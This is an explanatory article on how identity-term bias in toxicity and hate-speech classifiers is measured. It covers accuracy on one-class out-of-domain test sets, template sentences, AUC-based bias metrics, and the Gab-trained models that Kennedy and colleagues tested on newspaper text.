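# Accuracy on out-of-domain test sets as a measure of identity-term bias in text classifiers

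## Identity-term bias and the accuracy measure

Toxicity and hate speech classifiers are programs that estimate how abusive a piece of writing is. Websites use them to moderate comments, and AI developers use them to filter the text on which they train language models. Many of these classifiers flag harmless sentences, such as "I am a gay man", because the sentences mention a social group. A word that names such a group is an identity term, and identity-term bias is a difference in a classifier's performance that depends on which identity terms a text contains. Researchers often measure this bias by running the classifier on texts from a different source than its training data, chosen or written to contain many identity terms. They report accuracy, the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly, and interpret higher accuracy as less bias. Whether this interpretation is correct depends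 on the mix of texts in the test.

### From a score to a label

The best-known classifier of this kind is Perspective API, which the Google subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the API's last day of service.

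Perspective scores toxicity, which Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Hate speech is narrower. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) defines it as speech that attacks or promotes hatred of a group or one of its members because of their identity, such as ethnicity or religion. Under these definitions, calling a stranger an idiot is toxic but isn't hate speech. The measurement works the same way for both, since in each case the classifier should flag some texts and not others.

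A classifier usually gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and somebody has to pick a decision threshold above which the software flags the text. *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson in Google's machine learning course, gives the example of a spam filter that scores two emails 0.51 and 0.99. Both go to the spam folder at a threshold of 0.5, but only the second does at 0.95. A higher threshold therefore means fewer false alarms and more missed spam. Toxicity has no natural threshold. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers turned Perspective's scores into labels at ad hoc thresholds such as 0.7, often without reporting them. Jigsaw had also normalised the scores against a data set that was half toxic, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that seven in ten such comments on a real website are toxic.

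With a threshold in place, every text lands in one of four cells.

| | The text is hateful | The text is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier flags it | True positive | False positive |
| The classifier passes it | False negative | True negative |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags, and the false negative rate is the share of hateful texts that it misses. Accuracy is the share of all texts that it classifies correctly. Google points out in the same course that such figures change with the classification threshold.

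### How the bias gets into a classifier

In 2017 the technology site Engadget noted that Perspective gave "I am a gay black woman" a toxicity score of 87% (Fortune, 2017). Researchers at Jigsaw had seen the same problem in their own early models. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced it to the training data, which consisted of 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages that human raters had marked as toxic or not. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of comments overall. In a general test set from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training comments had about the same share, then roughly 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic, six times the average. The same calculation gives about 48% for "queer", 19% for "Muslim" and 11% for "black", which is barely above average.

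A classifier trained on such data learns that "gay" predicts toxicity because the two are correlated in that data. To learn otherwise, it would need to see enough harmless comments containing the word that treating it as a sign of toxicity caused errors during training. Dixon and colleagues argue that there were too few such comments. The shortness of a sentence like "I am a gay man" probably made the problem worse, since toxic comments tended to be short and the models were sensitive to length.

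According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, Jigsaw's team audited the labels before users discovered the problem. A second audit found that most comments with terms for race, religion and gender were toxic and that the raters had labeled them correctly, so rater error was not the cause. (In the Wikipedia counts, most comments with "gay" are toxic but most with "black" or "Muslim" are not, so the account may describe a different set of comments or may be imprecise.) Data collection can also produce this skew. Offensive posts make up less than 3% of social media content, as Yin and Zubiaga note, and a random sample would yield very few. Dataset builders therefore search for slurs, group names or the accounts of likely haters, which tends to bring in hateful mentions of a group and leave out most of the ordinary ones.

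*Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) gives the same explanation for current classifiers, and *UNMASK* (2026) measures the effect. Its experiments removed groups of words from online comments and recorded how far the predicted probability of toxicity fell in BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used language models. Removing terms for religion, race or sexual orientation lowered the probability by 43 to 49 percentage points, while removing insults such as "idiot" lowered it by about 66. Part of the fall for identity terms may be justified, since a hateful sentence can stop being hateful once its target is removed.

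Perspective still has this fault too. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested it on texts written by language models. It correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, including one that began "Gay people are awesome". About 85% of the texts it flagged for that group were therefore harmless. This is not the false positive rate, which is the share of all harmless texts about gay people that were flagged. The experiment repeated an earlier study in which the pattern had not appeared.

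In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), GLM, a large language model used as a hate speech classifier, wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of its 13 errors on statements about Black people involved slurs that Black people have reclaimed, and the test included reclaimed slurs for only some groups. When the wording was the same for every group, the gaps in false positives shrank toward zero, while the gaps in false negatives remained. Differences between groups can therefore come from the test as well as from the classifier.

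### Why the usual test misses it

Developers normally set aside part of their data before training and test the finished classifier on that part. This is an in-domain test set, and it contains the same imbalance as the training data.

Identity-term bias does little harm to overall accuracy on the Wikipedia data. The general test set that Dixon and colleagues used had 31,866 comments, of which about 3,059 were toxic. If the word frequencies were those given above, about 159 comments contained "gay", 92 of them toxic and 67 harmless. A classifier that flagged every comment containing "gay" would have a false positive rate of 100% on the harmless ones, but those 67 mistakes would lower its overall accuracy by only a fifth of a percentage point. If it flagged nothing else, it would still classify about 25 more comments correctly than a classifier that never flagged anything, so the bias would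 raise its in-domain accuracy.

A model can therefore do "deceptively well" on held-out data, as Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) put it in *HATECHECK*. Perspective had performed well on its test data before users found the problem. More generally, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) state in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* that a biased feature helps predict the label only in the data where the model picked it up. Exposing the bias requires an out-of-domain test set, whose texts come from another source or have another style.

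However, not every out-of-domain data set is suitable for measuring identity-term bias. Yin and Zubiaga cite falls of more than 30 points in F1, a score lowered by both missed hate speech and false alarms, when researchers moved hate speech models from one Twitter data set to another. Such falls have several causes. Data sets define hate speech differently, and in one popular collection two users wrote 65% of the hateful posts, so a model could learn their style instead of what makes a post hateful. A bias test set focuses on identity terms, for instance by using template sentences in which only the group's name changes, or newspaper articles that mention groups.

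### What accuracy is made of

Suppose a test set has N texts and a share p of them is hateful. There are then pN hateful texts, and the classifier gets pN × (1 − false negative rate) of them right. Of the (1 − p)N harmless texts it gets (1 − p)N × (1 − false positive rate) right. Adding the two and dividing by N gives

accuracy = p(1 − false negative rate) + (1 − p)(1 − false positive rate)

The formula also applies outside hate speech. Guesné, Hanser and colleagues (2024) derive it in *Mind your prevalence!* for models that predict the properties of chemical compounds, and *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* gives it for diagnosis. Accuracy is the average of a model's success rates on positive and negative cases, weighted by each group's share of the test set, and whoever assembles the test set chooses those shares. If a model correctly classifies 71% of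 positive cases and 89% of negative ones, its accuracy falls linearly from 89% on a set with no positives to 71% on a set with only positives. Guesné and colleagues also construct a case in which both success rates are lower on a second test set, but accuracy is higher because the share of positives has risen from 60% to 90%.

Real classifiers can swap ranks in the same way. HateCheck, a test suite by Röttger and colleagues, has 3,728 short cases, 2,563 of them hateful. In January 2021, SiftNinja, a commercial moderation service, labelled 9.0% of the hateful cases and 86.6% of the others correctly. The formula gives 0.6875 × 9.0 + 0.3125 × 86.6, or about 33%, which matches the published total of 33.2%. In December 2020, Perspective labelled 89.5% of the hateful cases and 48.2% of the others correctly. The table keeps these success rates fixed and changes only the mix of hateful and other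 texts.

| Share of hateful texts | Accuracy of SiftNinja | Accuracy of Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| 68.75% (HateCheck itself) | 33.2% | 76.6% |
| 50% | 47.8% | 68.9% |
| 9.6% (as in the Wikipedia test set) | 79.2% | 52.2% |
| 0% | 86.6% | 48.2% |

The two services would have equal accuracy if about 32% of the cases were hateful. The figures below the first row are only arithmetic and can't be used to forecast how either service would do on Wikipedia, because the harmless cases in HateCheck are deliberately hard.

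### Test sets with only harmless texts

The last row of the table describes a one-class test set, where every text is harmless. There p = 0, so the first half of the formula is zero and accuracy equals 1 − false positive rate. This makes accuracy unambiguous, since 92% can only mean that the classifier wrongly flagged 8% of the texts.

A test set without hateful examples doesn't penalize a classifier for missing hate. An always-harmless classifier, which never flags anything, has a false positive rate of zero and scores 100% on such a test. It would score 90.4% on the general Wikipedia test set, 50% on a set that is half hateful and 31% on HateCheck. Google gives an extreme example for ordinary data, in which 1% of cases are positive and a model that always predicts negative is 99% accurate "despite being useless". SiftNinja came close to being an always-harmless classifier. On HateCheck,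 it missed 91% of the hate but made no mistakes on the 315 neutral and positive statements about groups, such as "I love immigrants". A test made only of those statements would have given it a perfect score.

Raising the threshold can never lower accuracy on a one-class set where every flag is an error. A developer could therefore improve accuracy without changing how the model treats identity terms. A debiasing method (a change to the data, training or model meant to reduce bias) could do the same if it merely lowered all the model's scores. Ruling this out requires checking the false negative rate on another set at the same threshold.

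A single accuracy figure also doesn't compare a model's performance across identity terms. Dixon and colleagues say a model has this kind of bias if it performs better on comments with some identity terms than on comments with others. Take a one-class set in which half the texts mention Christians and half mention Muslims. A classifier that wrongly flags 10% of each half treats the two alike and scores 90%. One that wrongly flags 10% of the texts that mention Muslims and none of the others is biased, but it scores 95%.

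### A biased model and an unfair use

Dixon and colleagues also separate bias in a model from unfairness in its use. Every toxicity model has an intended bias, since it should score toxic comments higher than others. Unintended bias is any other bias in the model, such as giving high scores to comments that contain "gay" regardless of what they say. Unfairness is harm to people, and it depends on what a website does with the scores.

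Their example is one biased model used in several ways. If a site deletes every comment that scores above the threshold, people will find it harder to write about topics where the word "gay" comes up. If the site uses the scores only to decide which comments moderators read first, and publishes each after review, comments with "gay" move up the queue and may appear sooner, to the disadvantage of people who wrote about something else. If moderators review comments in groups and publish each batch together, the bias may not harm any author. Hartmann and colleagues discuss another use, filtering training data for language models. A false positive then removes a text about a group from the training data, and the language model may handle text about that group less well.

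Of these uses, accuracy best suits deletion, because deletion requires a threshold and each false positive removes a comment. Sorting comments into a queue requires only an order, and two models with the same accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 can order the same comments quite differently. For a site that only sorts its comments, accuracy on a bias test set therefore doesn't show whose comments will wait longest.

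## Template sentences with swapped identity words

Dixon and colleagues, who traced Perspective's false alarms to its Wikipedia training comments, also built a test set to measure them. They put each of 51 identity terms, including "gay", "Muslim", "elderly", "deaf" and "Canadian", into the same sentence templates. In these examples, TERM marks where the identity term goes.

| Harmless templates | Toxic templates |
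|---|---|
| I am TERM | I hate all TERM |
| I am a TERM person, ask me anything | I am a TERM person and I hate your guts and think you suck |
| TERM people are just like everyone else | TERM people are gross and universally terrible |

The templates produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, with about 1,500 for each term. Conversation AI's *Unintended Bias Analysis*, the guide to the project's code and data, explains that "I am a tall man" and "I am a gay man" differ in only one word, so a model that scores the second as far more toxic may be biased. The set is out-of-domain because the researchers wrote its sentences from templates, while the training data came from real discussions. Later studies used the set alongside other bias tests.

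### Adding harmless text to the training data

Dixon and colleagues used the set to test a debiasing method. They trained a baseline convolutional neural network on the original Wikipedia comments, and a second model on those comments plus 4,620 harmless passages containing the identity terms with the most skewed counts. The additions brought each term's toxic share down to the average for the whole data set, with short and long comments balanced separately. The passages came from Wikipedia articles because harmless comments with these words were too rare to collect easily. The team assumed that article text was harmless, and when they checked 1,000 examples, 99.5% were.

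Any improvement might have come simply from more training text, so a third model, the random control, received 4,620 randomly chosen passages from Wikipedia articles. The team trained each model ten times because chance in training makes results differ somewhat between runs on the same data.

The models were scored by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen toxic text a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A model that ranks every toxic text above every harmless one has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. Unlike accuracy, AUC needs no decision threshold.

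| | Baseline | Mitigated model | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, general test set | 0.960 | 0.959 | 0.957 |
| AUC, template set | 0.952 | 0.960 | 0.946 |
| False positive equality difference | 74.13 | 52.94 | 77.72 |
| False negative equality difference | 36.73 | 30.73 | 36.91 |

Adding the chosen passages reduced the share of wrongly ordered pairs in the template set from 4.8% to 4.0%, and the AUC on ordinary comments barely fell. Adding random passages slightly lowered both AUCs, so the gain came from the choice of text rather than the amount.

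The equality differences do require a threshold. For each model, the team took the one at which the false positive and false negative rates were equal on the general test set. They then computed the model's false positive rate on all the template sentences (FPR) and on the sentences with each term *t* (FPR*ₜ*), and added up the gaps:

false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPR*ₜ*|

A model with the same false positive rate for every term scores zero. The targeted passages cut this sum by 29%, while the random ones raised it by 5%. The corresponding sum for false negatives also fell, so error rates became more even across terms for toxic sentences as well as harmless ones.

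The sum of 74.13 is too large to come from a single model. An error rate lies between 0 and 1, so 51 gaps can't add up to more than 51. The actual maximum is about half that, because the overall rate is roughly the average of the rates for the terms. The figure may be a total over the ten training runs, which would make it about 7.4 per run. Google's *Conversation AI's Pinned AUC Unintended Model Bias Demo* (2018) does report one equality difference for several runs together. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, got 7.69 for a single model on a newer version of the templates. Dixon and colleagues don't explain the scale, so readers can compare the sums within their table but not with sums published elsewhere.

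### What one pooled score hides

Suppose a model's only mistake on the template set is to flag every harmless sentence containing "gay", "lesbian" or "homosexual". If the 51 terms appear equally often, its false positive rate is 3/51, or 5.9%, and its accuracy is 97.1%, since half the sentences are toxic. A model that wrongly flags 5.9% of the harmless sentences for every term has the same accuracy. But the equality difference is about 5.6 for the first model and zero for the second.

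A pooled AUC has a similar weakness, and Dixon and colleagues say it gives only a "limited picture" of bias. They illustrate this with an invented model and three sets of comments, each containing one of the words "tall", "average" and "short". The model gives much higher scores to comments with "short", whether or not they are toxic. Within each set, toxic comments still mostly score above harmless ones, so the AUC is 0.93 for all three and doesn't reveal that the model treats the words differently. When the sets are combined, many harmless comments with "short" score above toxic comments with "tall", and the AUC falls to 0.79. The lower AUC indicates a problem but not which word causes it, and a model that was simply poor at recognizing toxicity could score just as low.

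The team addressed this with a measure called pinned AUC. For each term, they computed the AUC on an equal mix of texts containing the term and texts drawn from the whole test set. In the invented example, pinned AUC is 0.84 for "tall" and "average" but 0.79 for "short", which identifies "short" as the affected word. In the real experiment, the sum of the gaps between each term's pinned AUC and the overall AUC fell from 6.37 for the baseline to 4.07 for the mitigated model.

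A year later, the same group showed in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) that pinned AUC works only if every term has the same share of toxic texts. They randomly deleted half of the harmless sentences containing "gay" from the template set. The pinned AUC for "gay" in an early version of Perspective's toxicity model rose from 0.87 to 0.91, although the model had not changed.

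The cause is a change in how much each kind of pair counts. Pinned AUC averages over four kinds of pairs, and the false alarms on "gay" show up in those that pair a harmless sentence containing "gay" with a toxic sentence from the general sample. These make up a quarter of all pairs in the balanced set but only about 17% after the deletion, so the model's worst errors count for less. Real comments are rarely as evenly mixed as templates, so pinned AUC is of little use on them.

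### Five measures in place of one

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, replaced pinned AUC with five measures for each identity group. Each measure compares either texts that mention the group with texts that don't (the "background"), or toxic texts with harmless ones within the group.

| Measure | Texts compared | What a poor value means |
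|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Toxic and harmless texts that mention the group | The model can't tell them apart within the group |
| Background positive, subgroup negative (BPSN) AUC | Toxic background texts and harmless texts about the group | False positives for the group are likely |
| Background negative, subgroup positive (BNSP) AUC | Harmless background texts and toxic texts about the group | False negatives for the group are likely |
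| Negative average equality gap | Harmless texts from both sides | Harmless texts about the group score too high or too low |
| Positive average equality gap | Toxic texts from both sides | Toxic texts about the group score too high or too low |

The ideal value for each of the three AUCs is 1. An average equality gap compares texts that are all toxic or all harmless. It is ½ minus the probability that a random background text scores higher than a random text about the group. It ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and at zero neither kind of text tends to score higher. The AUCs fall only when a shift in scores is large enough to put harmless texts above toxic ones, but the gaps also change with smaller shifts. Each metric compares two sets of texts, and each set is either all toxic or all harmless, so deleting a random half of the harmless "gay" sentences would not change the expected values.

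If a group's scores have the same averages as the background's but are more spread out, and the scores of toxic and harmless texts don't overlap, none of the suite's five measures detects the difference. Averaging a measure over all identity terms also hides which term the model handles badly. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022), a later work on debiasing, reports each of the three AUCs this way.

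Borkan and colleagues applied the measures to two versions of Perspective's model. TOXICITY@1 was the original, and the developers had trained TOXICITY@6 with the added-text method. On a template set with 50 terms, the largest changes between the two versions were in BPSN AUC.

| Term | BPSN AUC, @1 | BPSN AUC, @6 | Negative equality gap, @1 | Negative equality gap, @6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
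| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| black | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| straight | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.26 | −0.17 |

The original model did worse than chance on "homosexual". In 57% of pairs, it gave a harmless sentence with that word a higher score than a toxic sentence about another group. Subgroup AUC was at least 0.98 for every term, so the model separated toxic from harmless sentences about gay people but scored both kinds too high.

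The newer model had mostly stopped ranking harmless "gay" sentences above toxic ones, but the equality gap for "gay" had hardly changed. A gap of 0.47 means that a harmless sentence with "gay" still scored higher than a harmless background sentence 97% of the time. The improvement would matter on a website that deletes comments scoring above a high threshold, but a website that sorts comments for review could still place harmless comments with "gay" ahead of nearly all other harmless comments.

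These results apply only to Perspective as it was in 2019. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw later retrained the model without numbered versions or a log of changes. A later version labelled 49% fewer prompts as toxic in one well-known collection.

### Artificial sentences and fixed lists

Borkan and colleagues also tested both versions on real text. They collected 1.8 million online forum comments and had people rate their toxicity and mark which identities 450,000 of them mentioned. Both models showed more bias here than on the templates, although the groups that fared worst were broadly the same. TOXICITY@6 improved on comments of under 100 characters, for which the developers had added the most training text. It improved much less on comments of all lengths, so the fix may not have carried over to longer ones. Such a failure can't show up in a test set made entirely of short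 sentences. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports that Jigsaw's engineers, on releasing the data, wrote that template comments have none of the "complexity and variety" of real ones.

Classifiers can also do badly on templates for reasons unrelated to identity. Sobhani and Delany (2024), in *Towards Fairer NLP Models*, trained classifiers on three hate speech data sets and averaged their accuracy over the offensive and harmless classes. The averages were 82.7%, 93.0% and 80.8% on held-out posts, and 68.6%, 73.0% and 78.5% on 1,480 template sentences about men and women. Sobhani and Delany conclude that the templates don't reflect what people write in those data sets.

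In an earlier experiment, described in *Measuring Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, Sobhani, Sengupta and Delany (2023) tested three classifiers on 3,006 template sentences with male, female and gender-neutral words, such as "brother", "sister" and "sibling". The classifiers correctly labelled 91% to 99% of the harmless sentences but only 37% to 48% of the abusive ones, so their low accuracy came mostly from missed abuse.

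Accuracy was also a poor guide to how evenly the classifiers treated the three groups. A classifier trained on the Abusive Tweets collection got 73% of the sentences right, and its BPSN AUC was 0.98 for female words and 0.99 for male ones. A classifier trained on another collection got 71% right, but its BPSN AUC was 0.78 for female words and 0.90 for male ones. The second classifier was far more likely to rank harmless sentences about women above abusive sentences about others. Sobhani and colleagues accept that their templates don't fully represent real abuse but defend them as a way to find bias. Their results support this if the templates are used to compare groups rather than overall accuracies.

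The word list also limits the test. Raters can recognize that "same-sex marriage" or "people who do not believe in any god" refers to a group, but a search for listed terms would miss such phrases. Words like "black" and "white" also have meanings unrelated to people, a problem Dixon and colleagues left to future work. In their experiment, they used the list both to choose extra training text and to build the test, so a good result shows that the method worked for words it targeted. The method may not help with other words. In the real comments, Borkan and colleagues saw no improvement for the Black and Asian groups, for which the developers had added no text.

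### How much the wording matters

Even with the list of identity words fixed, researchers have to choose the templates. Seshadri and colleagues examined how much that choice matters, using five templates from the newer version of Dixon's set and a RoBERTa model trained on Wikipedia comments. They wrote 43 rewordings with roughly the same meaning and had a small group of experts review them. For example, they changed "NAME is a ADJECTIVE TERM" to "NAME can be described as a ADJECTIVE TERM".

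The rewording lowered the model's false positive equality difference from 7.69 to 5.78 and raised its false negative equality difference from 1.22 to 2.77. A developer who required a false negative equality difference below 2 would have approved this model on the original sentences and rejected it on the reworded ones.

Results also differed between the original templates, with a false positive equality difference of 1.96 on "I am/hate TERM" and 19.2 on "You are a ADJECTIVE TERM". This difference was not visible in the published total because one template supplied 72,000 of the 75,700 sentences and largely determined the result. A test set with many sentences is therefore not necessarily varied.

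This experiment used one toxicity model, so it doesn't show whether rewording would change which of two toxicity models looks less biased. In *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) found that the ranking of models on two bias benchmarks for other language tasks could change when they paraphrased the examples or drew a different random sample of them.

### Why researchers still use templates

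Templates have two advantages over real comments. Researchers know the correct labels because they write each sentence to be clearly toxic or clearly harmless, whereas labels for real comments depend on raters who may disagree or share the bias under study. Templates also hold everything except the identity term constant, so different error rates for "gay" and "tall" must come from the model's response to those words. In Borkan and colleagues' real data, by contrast, 28% of the comments that mentioned gay people were toxic, against 8% of all comments. Comments about different groups probably differ in subject and tone too, and a model may make more mistakes about one group because the comments about it are harder to judge.

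For this reason, researchers have kept using the method after moving on from the models it was built for. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, swapped identity words to test commercial moderation services, and *Same Sentence, Different Construct* does the same with large language models. Seshadri and colleagues recommend larger and more varied template sets, such as HateCheck, and hand-written test sets where these exist. They don't call for abandoning templates.

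Other researchers take test sentences from real text. Sobhani and Delany's program searches held-out data for grammatical patterns such as "my mother" or "his name" and sorts the texts by gender. On one collection of social media posts, a classifier's accuracy on harmless posts was 10.9 percentage points lower for posts about women than for posts about men. The method takes little work and tests the classifier on the kind of text it was built for. But it doesn't use names and covers only two genders, and 18% of its gender labels on Jigsaw's comments were wrong. Unlike sentences made from a template, the texts it compares also differ in more than gender, so part of the 10.9-point gap may reflect other differences between the posts.

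Conversation AI's "fuzzed" test set combines the two approaches by taking real Wikipedia comments and replacing each identity term with a randomly chosen one. Researchers compare a model's performance before and after the swap. A model that relies on "gay" as a sign of toxicity should do worse afterwards, because the word no longer appears mainly in the same kinds of comments as in the training data. The comments keep their natural length and variety, but a random swap can produce nonsense or change whether a comment is toxic, in which case the original label no longer applies.

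## Newspaper articles that mention identity groups

Newspapers are a large source of natural text in which identity terms are common and hate speech is rare. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (Kennedy, Jin and colleagues, 2020) used newspaper articles to measure false positives. For example, a BERT classifier wrongly flagged a New York Times sentence reporting that, for many Africans, "the most threatening kind of ethnic hatred is black against black".

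The team trained the classifiers on text from two websites with a lot of hate speech. One was Gab, a social network popular with the American far right. The team labelled a random sample of Gab posts, counting a post as hateful if it degraded people or called for violence, and trained on 24,353 of them, of which 8.3% were hateful. The other was Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, which supplied 7,896 training sentences, of which 13.4% were hateful.

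To find identity terms, Kennedy and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the Gab posts. Such a classifier gives each word a fixed weight, which shows how strongly the word pushes a text toward "hateful". From the words with the largest weights, they picked 25 by hand, including "muslim", "jews", "gay", "black" and "women". A few, such as "race" and "religion", don't name any particular group. For Stormfront, they kept only the 10 terms that were also top features in a linear classifier for that site.

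They then collected a random sample of New York Times articles containing these words, balanced across the terms. The set for the Gab models has 12,500 articles, about 500 per term, and the set for the Stormfront models has 5,000 articles and 10 terms. Kennedy and colleagues describe the articles as free of hate speech, "excepting quotation", and label all of them harmless. Both sets therefore contain only one class, and an accuracy of 78% means that the classifier flagged 22% of the articles.

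"Articles" may be a loose term for the test items. The one example in the notes to the team's code, *Official code release for ACL 2020 paper Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers*, is a two-sentence passage about Islam in Saudi Arabia, listed under the keyword "muslim". Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) used New York Times text again, with a different decision threshold, and call the items sentences in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*.

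### Penalizing the weight of identity terms

The easiest way to stop a classifier from relying on a word is to delete it. Kennedy and colleagues tried this as a baseline, removing the listed terms from both the training and the test texts. But some sentences are hateful only because of the group they mention, and a classifier can't recognize those sentences as hateful once the group's name is removed.

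Explanation regularization keeps the words in the text but penalizes the model during training for relying on them. To measure how much a word contributes to a prediction, the team used an existing algorithm called Sampling and Occlusion.

Take the sentence "She married a Muslim doctor". The classifier produces one raw output for "hate" and one for "not hate", and *s*(*x*) is the difference between them. The algorithm replaces "Muslim" with a blank and computes *s* again. If *s* falls, the word was pushing the sentence toward "hate". But the size of the fall could depend on the neighbouring words, so the algorithm has a language model fill in other words around "Muslim", as in "She met a Muslim student", and repeats the comparison. The importance of the word, φ(*w*), is the average change over these versions:

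φ(*w*) = average of [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *w*)]

During training, the team used five sampled contexts for each word. They squared the importance of every listed term in a text, added up the squares and attached the result to the ordinary training loss, which measures classification errors:

total loss = classification loss + α × Σ φ(*w*)²

Training adjusts the model to reduce the total loss. Because the penalty squares a term's importance, the term adds to the loss whether it pushes the prediction toward "hate" or away from it. The number α sets the strength of the penalty. A term with an importance of 2 adds 0.4 to the loss at α = 0.1 and 4 at α = 1.0, so at the higher setting, using the term must improve classification much more to be worthwhile.

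Because φ is an average over many contexts, the model can still use an identity term together with particular surrounding words. Kennedy and colleagues suggest this may be why their method detects hate better than word removal does. They also tested a version that needs less computation because it skips the sampling and measures each word's effect only in its original sentence. That version penalizes the model even when the identity term matters because of its context.

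### The trade-off with in-domain performance

The team trained each BERT model ten times and reported the average and the standard deviation, which measures how much the runs differed. For the Gab posts, they reported precision, the share of flagged posts that are hateful, and recall, the share of hateful posts that the model flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

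| Model trained on Gab | Precision | Recall | In-domain F1 | Newspaper accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 69.87 | 66.83 | 67.91 ± 3.1 | 77.79 ± 4.8 |
| Word removal | 67.61 | 60.08 | 63.44 ± 3.1 | 89.78 ± 3.8 |
| Regularization, no sampling, α = 0.1 | 60.56 | 69.72 | 64.14 ± 3.2 | 89.43 ± 4.3 |
| Regularization, α = 0.1 | 70.17 | 69.03 | 69.52 ± 1.3 | 83.16 ± 5.0 |
| Regularization, α = 1.0 | 64.29 | 69.41 | 66.67 ± 2.5 | 90.06 ± 2.6 |

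Plain BERT flagged about 2,800 of the 12,500 articles. Word removal cut that to about 1,300 but also lowered recall on Gab by almost seven points. Kennedy and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they deleted random subsets of the 25 words from a linear classifier's data. The more words they removed, the fewer articles the classifier flagged and the worse it detected hate on Gab. Removing all 25 raised newspaper accuracy from 75.6% to 89.7% and lowered F1 on Gab from 59.6 to 53.4.

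This is why they judge the two scores together. They think a model should match identity terms with the right context instead of ignoring them, but a model that ignores them can still score well on newspaper accuracy alone. A classifier that labels every text harmless would also get 100% on the newspaper articles, while its recall on Gab would be zero.

Word removal and regularization at α = 1.0 are indistinguishable in newspaper accuracy. They differ by 0.28 points, or 35 articles, while repeated runs of the same method typically differed by 2.6 to 3.8 points. With ten runs each, chance would commonly produce a gap of about 1.5 points. The case for regularization over word removal therefore depends on the in-domain score, where α = 1.0 leads by 3.2 points of F1. This lead is probably real, because it is about two and a half times the gap that chance would commonly produce in that score.

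How much that lead is worth depends on the test set. The Gab test set was 23% hateful, against 8.3% for the training posts, because the team drew it to cover different target groups. The published precision and recall imply that the model wrongly flagged about 8.8% of harmless Gab posts with word removal and 11.8% with α = 1.0. If those rates and the recall stayed the same on a set that was 8.3% hateful, F1 would be about 47 for word removal and 46 for α = 1.0, and the lead would be gone. The milder setting of α = 0.1 would still come out ahead, at about 51. (These are estimates from averages, and the harmless posts in a different sample might be easier or harder.)

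The lead also disappeared when the team tested the Gab-trained models on Stormfront. F1 was 42.8 for plain BERT, 41.9 for α = 0.1, 39.2 for α = 1.0 and 39.1 for word removal. When trained on Stormfront and tested on Gab, the regularized models scored two to three points higher than plain BERT, but plain BERT's runs varied by 5.5 points.

At α = 1.0, the false positive rate fell from 22% to 10% on newspaper text but rose from about 9% to 12% on harmless posts from Gab, the in-domain data. Recall on Gab also rose slightly. The method therefore did not simply lower all of the model's scores, since the model would then have flagged fewer Gab posts as well. The improvement was specific to the newspaper text.

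Choosing between the two values of α means deciding how to weigh F1 against newspaper accuracy, and Kennedy and colleagues don't propose a weighting. For later versions of the method, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, pick the α with the highest harmonic mean of accuracy and a fairness score. The harmonic mean of the F1 and newspaper accuracy in the table is 76.6 for α = 1.0, 75.7 for α = 0.1, 74.3 for word removal and 72.5 for plain BERT. A website that wanted fewer false alarms on posts like Gab's could reasonably weight the scores differently and prefer α = 0.1, which has higher precision on those posts and almost the same recall.

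*Context Reduces Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection Algorithms* (Dawson, 2020), the University of Southern California's announcement of the work, reported that accuracy in "identifying hate versus non-hate" rose from 77% to 90%. The newspaper set contains no texts labelled hateful, so these numbers measure only false positives. Dawson omitted the Gab scores and the finding that deleting 25 words had produced the same 90%.

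### One word list for training and testing

The team selected the newspaper articles using the same 25 words that the penalty targets, so the test, like Dixon and colleagues' template experiment, does not measure bias involving unlisted terms. A high score is still informative because the model learned from Gab posts, which are very different from newspaper articles.

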